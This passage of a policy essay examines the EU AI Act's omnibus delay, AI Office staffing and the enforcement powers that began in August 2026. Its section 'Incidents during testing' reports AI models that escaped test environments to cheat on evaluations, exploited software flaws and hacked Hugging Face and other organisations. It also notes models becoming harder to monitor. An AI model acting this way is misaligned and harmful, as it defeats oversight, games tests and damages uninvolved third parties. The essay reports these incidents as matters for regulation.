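### The case against reopening the Act

Campaign groups had opposed delaying or amending the Act since July 2025. The European consumer organisation BEUC argued in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that dominant companies in the data industry, all of them non-European, would gain the most from reopening the Act. It also expected this to create more legal uncertainty and undermine the work of companies that had already prepared.

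AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* accused the Commission of reopening the law instead of supplying guidance, resources and timely standards. The criticism is fair about the Commission's own guidelines. But by early 2026, the missing standards were not going to be ready by August, whoever was at fault, and keeping that date would have left companies to deal with the consequences.

A more serious objection to the delay is its effect on the public. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, warned that a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge. EU data protection law still applies in such cases, but until December 2027 the company that supplies the lender's software has no duty under the AI Act to check its data for bias or to make human oversight possible.

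The delay will affect some systems even after it ends. The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly, so a later date also exempts systems launched in the meantime. The omnibus also specifies that if one unit is sold before that date, later units of the same model are exempt too. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Software companies update their products often, so many products may lose the exemption.

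Campaigners did win one concession. The Commission had proposed to scrap public registration for systems that are in a sensitive area but that their providers consider low-risk. EDRi's *AI Omnibus* (2026), with 60 signatories including the digital rights network itself, argued that this would weaken enforcement while barely helping companies. The final law kept registration in a simpler form. This was not enough for EDRi, which joined Amnesty International and others in urging lawmakers to reject the May deal.

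The missing standards are a good reason to have moved the high-risk dates, but not to change the rules for machinery or staff training. The EU could have postponed the dates in a separate law, as it did in 2025 with its sustainability rules, a precedent the industry statement itself cites. The wider changes also did not satisfy critics of the high-risk rules. One such critique, Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concluded that the EU had only gained time.

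### How far Uuk's arguments apply

A limited search found no statement by Uuk or FLI for or against the omnibus. The newsletter covered the proposal from the first drafts to the final deal, but summarised other people's views. Uuk's published arguments are about GPAI, and several of them do not apply to the high-risk rules.

The clearest example is his claim with Caroli that the compliance tools were ready. GPAI providers at least had the Code before their duties began, while providers of high-risk systems were still waiting for key standards a few months before theirs. Someone could therefore oppose the GPAI pause because the Code was available and, without contradiction, support a high-risk delay because key standards were missing.

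Any start-up that sells software for hiring, education or credit scoring may have to meet the high-risk rules, so the argument about ten rich companies does not apply here either. These start-ups would also have had less protection from early mistakes than GPAI providers, which had a first year without fines. National authorities could have fined providers of high-risk systems from the day their duties began.

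Uuk and Tamkivi's distinction between red tape and safeguards is still useful here, but harder to draw. Keeping logs is paperwork for a company, but a rejected job applicant may need those logs to find out what went wrong. A delay would postpone that protection, whereas simplifying Belgium's notary procedure would not reduce anyone's protection.

Caroli and Uuk's warning about legal certainty applies most directly. A recruitment software company that took the August 2026 deadline seriously had to spend money on compliance while the EU debated whether to change the date. The company learned the final date only weeks before the original deadline, and competitors that had waited got another 16 months.

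## Whether the AI Office can enforce the rules

The omnibus left the GPAI duties on schedule, so their effect now depends largely on how well the AI Office enforces them. In autumn 2025, Uuk called the Office's hiring delays "concerning" in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* and said it needed more people to do its work and meet the Act's deadlines.

### Slow hiring

Hiring took several months, and Uuk said some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. He considered the problem more urgent because leading developers had shown interest in using the Code of Practice as a baseline worldwide. He argued that such rules needed top experts behind them to be credible abroad.

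The article disclosed that FLI donates to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, but it also quoted several people without that connection whose comments support Uuk's complaint. The Irish lawmaker Michael McNamara said the salaries would be good in almost any other sector but could not compete with what AI specialists earn. Recent job advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000, with little tax to pay. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales and an unwritten political wish to balance nationalities. Staff must also be EU citizens, and Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said very few Europeans have the right skills. Many of those with the skills move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

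A quicker procedure would therefore solve only part of the problem. Before the Office was fully running, the Future of Life Institute (2024) published a manifesto for the Commission that called for competitive salaries and for staff on loan from industry and civil society, a method the UK had used. Such staff would bring current knowledge, but someone on loan from OpenAI, for example, could hardly investigate that company.

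The Office did attract some strong candidates, including researchers from Oxford, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute. At least two of the Office's staff moved to the British institute in 2025. The search for a lead scientific adviser best supports Uuk's complaint. The Centre for Future Generations objected to the vacancy in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* when the Office was about 100 days old. Applications closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty when Transformer's article appeared. In August 2026, the European Commission announced that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor.

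### The comparison with the UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, while the whole AI Office had just over 125. Transformer, citing the Centre for Future Generations, reported that the institute began with £100 million and the Office had €46.5 million. Uuk pointed out that many of the institute's staff may work only on advanced AI and have no law to enforce. He found it "hard to understand" why the Office was "much less ambitious".

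The two bodies do different work. The institute studies models and relies on developers to cooperate. The Office has to interpret a law, investigate companies and justify its decisions, and it also promotes the use of AI. It can require companies to run tests and hand over the results, so it may need fewer researchers than an institute that runs its own experiments. The budgets are even harder to compare, since the British figure is start-up funding for a research programme.

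To check a developer's safety tests, however, the Office needs the same kind of specialist as the institute. The closest comparison for that work is between the institute's 90 technical staff and the Office's AI safety unit, which had about 40 people in 2026. By this measure too, the British had roughly twice as many.

Ambition is one possible explanation, and staffing rules are another. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs and pay more than usual civil service rates. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the government had deliberately freed it from much of the normal bureaucracy. The Commission could ask for a larger budget, but it would also have to relax its staffing rules to recruit in the same way.

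### Uuk's case for an adaptable law

Uuk was more positive in the essay he published on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before enforcement began. He was answering critics who say ChatGPT surprised the EU and proved that regulators always lag behind technology. He argued that lawmakers had adapted by adding the GPAI rules during the negotiations, leaving the details to an updatable Code and tasking the AI Office with keeping the rules current.

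The AI Office's staff of just over 125 had appeared in Transformer in an account of shortages. In the essay, Uuk cited the same number as evidence that the Office was up and running, and he expected the staff to grow towards the 140 or more planned in 2024. He also pointed to the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the Office and are not allowed to have ties to AI providers.

Uuk's account of how the Act was drafted shows that legislators could adapt the text while they were still free to rewrite it. It is weaker evidence that the AI Office will update the Code quickly, because updates require staff who understand the latest models. The case for an adaptable law therefore depends on the Office's hiring, which Uuk had criticised the year before.

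He conceded much of this, accepting that critics could question the reliance on a voluntary Code. He wrote that the law's effectiveness would depend on "institutional capacity, and political willingness to enforce difficult decisions", and that nobody could judge either until the Commission had used its powers.

### The powers that began on 2 August 2026

Eliška Andrš, a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), wrote an overview of these powers, which are in four articles of the Act. FLI summarised the overview in the newsletter.

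| Article | What the Commission can do to a GPAI provider |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and require access to it |
| 93 | Request compliance or risk-reduction measures, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| 101 | Impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

A company can be fined without breaking any safety rule. In The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, explained that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is enough.

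Access to models may be the most important change. The EU asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026. Henna Virkkunen of the Commission told a member of the European Parliament that such access would become mandatory where necessary, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work*.

The Office is small and can't watch every company itself, so it needs information from others. National authorities can ask it to enforce the rules, companies that build on a model can complain about its provider, and the Scientific Panel can warn of systemic risks. The Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers.

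### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents GPAI providers, described the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

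In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent humans or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. This gives some support to Caroli and Uuk's 2025 claim that companies lacked the will to meet the transparency and copyright duties. But not every missing summary was a breach, because the deadline for older models has not yet passed.

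Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but she said they included some developers of the most advanced models. She added that the Commission was already in close contact with others and had not written to every provider. Uuk later told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that MLex had reported requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to respond. By late November, the Commission had not publicly gone beyond asking questions. It is too early to call enforcement weak, but the Office has not yet publicly evaluated a model against a developer's wishes or defended a fine.

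### Incidents during testing

The requests followed several alarming incidents. In July 2026, two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship, Sol, broke out of a test environment to cheat on an evaluation. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. On 31 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing, according to McNeil (2026) in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*.

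Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quoted him as urging the Office to use its powers more actively. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act. Both accounts could be true if the notification came after the blog post.

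It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that The New York Times called this a murky area because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the same doubt about models that escape from a test environment.

The exemption has a sensible purpose, since developers need to provoke dangerous behaviour in tests to correct it before release, and they might test less if every failure exposed them to a fine. But a test is no longer internal once it damages another company's systems, and Hugging Face was not part of OpenAI's experiment.

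The exemption is also harder to rely on for a model that is already on the market, because its provider is already subject to the Article 55 duties on systemic risks, including loss of control. Stan's description of Sol as OpenAI's flagship suggests that at least one of the models may have been on the market. The exemption protects a company most clearly when it tests an unreleased model or uses a model only internally. Jahangir noted that scientific advisers want stronger oversight of models developed for internal use.

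The Commission can gather facts before it settles the legal question. It has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what safety practices the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which cites the news outlet Rapporteur. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If it fines either company over an unreleased model, it will have to explain why the exemption does not apply.

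### How many people enforce the rules

Published staff numbers for the Office seem to conflict, mostly because they cover different groups and dates.

| Date | Group | Staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Whole Office | Over 125, with 35 more planned by the end of the year | Transformer |
| Before August 2026 | Whole Office | Over 140 | Pisonero Hernández |
| Before August 2026 | AI safety unit | Over 40 | Pisonero Hernández |
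| 28 July 2026 | Unit that evaluates advanced models | 36 | Stan |
| 31 July 2026 | Additional staff for the Office | 38 | McNeil |
| Late September 2026 | AI safety unit | About 40 | New York Times, cited by Uuk |

Stan's 36 probably also refers to the safety unit, and a different way of counting could explain the small gap. The 38 additional people are a separate group. If they had all joined the safety unit by September, it would have almost doubled, but the New York Times still counted about 40. Some may work elsewhere in the Office or may not have started yet, or the 38 may belong to an earlier plan. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported that the Office wanted 53 more people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme for testing companies' AI systems.

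Several groups have called the safety staff too small. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the Office's safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people. In 2026 eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked for the enforcement team to grow from 36 people to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' Czech report *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The report does not name the think tanks, and a limited search did not establish whether FLI was one of them.

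AI Founders expected 36 officials to react to complaints instead of checking companies systematically. That approach is likely for the dozens of providers with only basic GPAI duties, but less certain for the strictest rules, which by Uuk and Tamkivi's estimate cover only about ten companies. With forty people, there would be about four for each company. They could follow each developer's safety work closely, but might struggle to evaluate several new models at once.

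Even with more staff, the AI Office would still depend heavily on what companies choose to tell it. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that they do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make companies easier to compare without dictating what they choose. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, the policy groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain noted that the strictest duties rest on companies' own declarations and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The newsletter does not name FLI among the signatories.

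### Whether the Commission is willing to act

Voss also criticized the Commission's conduct after the hacking incidents. The newsletter, citing POLITICO, reported that he called the Commission's working methods too slow for AI and said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. He belongs to the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, so his criticism is harder to dismiss as opposition politics.

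Virkkunen has defended the Act as a strong basis for dealing with AI agents and promised to keep enforcing it. Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) similarly described the EU as considering the Act powerful enough because companies must assess and reduce risks or face large fines and even bans. This defence addresses the criticism that the law is too weak, but not Voss's complaint about how the Commission uses it.

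Enforcing the rules could provoke US retaliation. In July, US President Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion under a different law, The Next Web reported. The New York Times found that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to toughen AI regulation, partly because of the possible economic and geopolitical consequences. Uuk's essay named political willingness as one condition for success, and a larger staff would not remove this pressure.

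### Uuk's recent statements

In the October interview with Jahangir, Uuk called the start of enforcement a "key milestone". Much of his overview reported others' views, including Voss's criticism and von der Leyen's warning about AI agents that escape their environments. He also described lawmakers' concern that the public and European businesses lack full protection when large developers' experiments cause harm. Voss, Benifei and others want new liability rules to determine who pays for such harm. The Commission can fine a developer under the AI Act, but a fine does not compensate a company whose systems a model has damaged.

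On 19 November Uuk and Andrš published a more technical document, the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The draft regulation sets out how the Commission must conduct cases about AI systems, but it does not cover cases about GPAI models, such as those that might follow from the August requests.

This procedure is needed because the omnibus expanded the Office's supervision of AI systems. The Office now enforces the rules for systems whose provider also developed the underlying GPAI model, and for systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. If OpenAI sells a chatbot that runs on its own model, for example, the Office supervises both the chatbot and the model. Articles 75c and 75d require the Commission to set the procedure for such cases.

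Uuk and Andrš broadly supported the draft's safeguards for "access to the file", which lets a company see the evidence against it. They also supported its limitation periods, the time limits on the Commission's power to act. They asked for stronger protection for third parties that give the Commission information, and for equal treatment in procedural time limits.

Protecting third parties can conflict with giving the company under investigation access to the file. A software company that reports a problem with OpenAI's chatbot may depend on OpenAI's models, and could suffer if OpenAI learned who had complained. But OpenAI needs to see enough of the evidence to defend itself. If the final rules expose informants, fewer will come forward, and the Office's own staff will have to find more of the problems.
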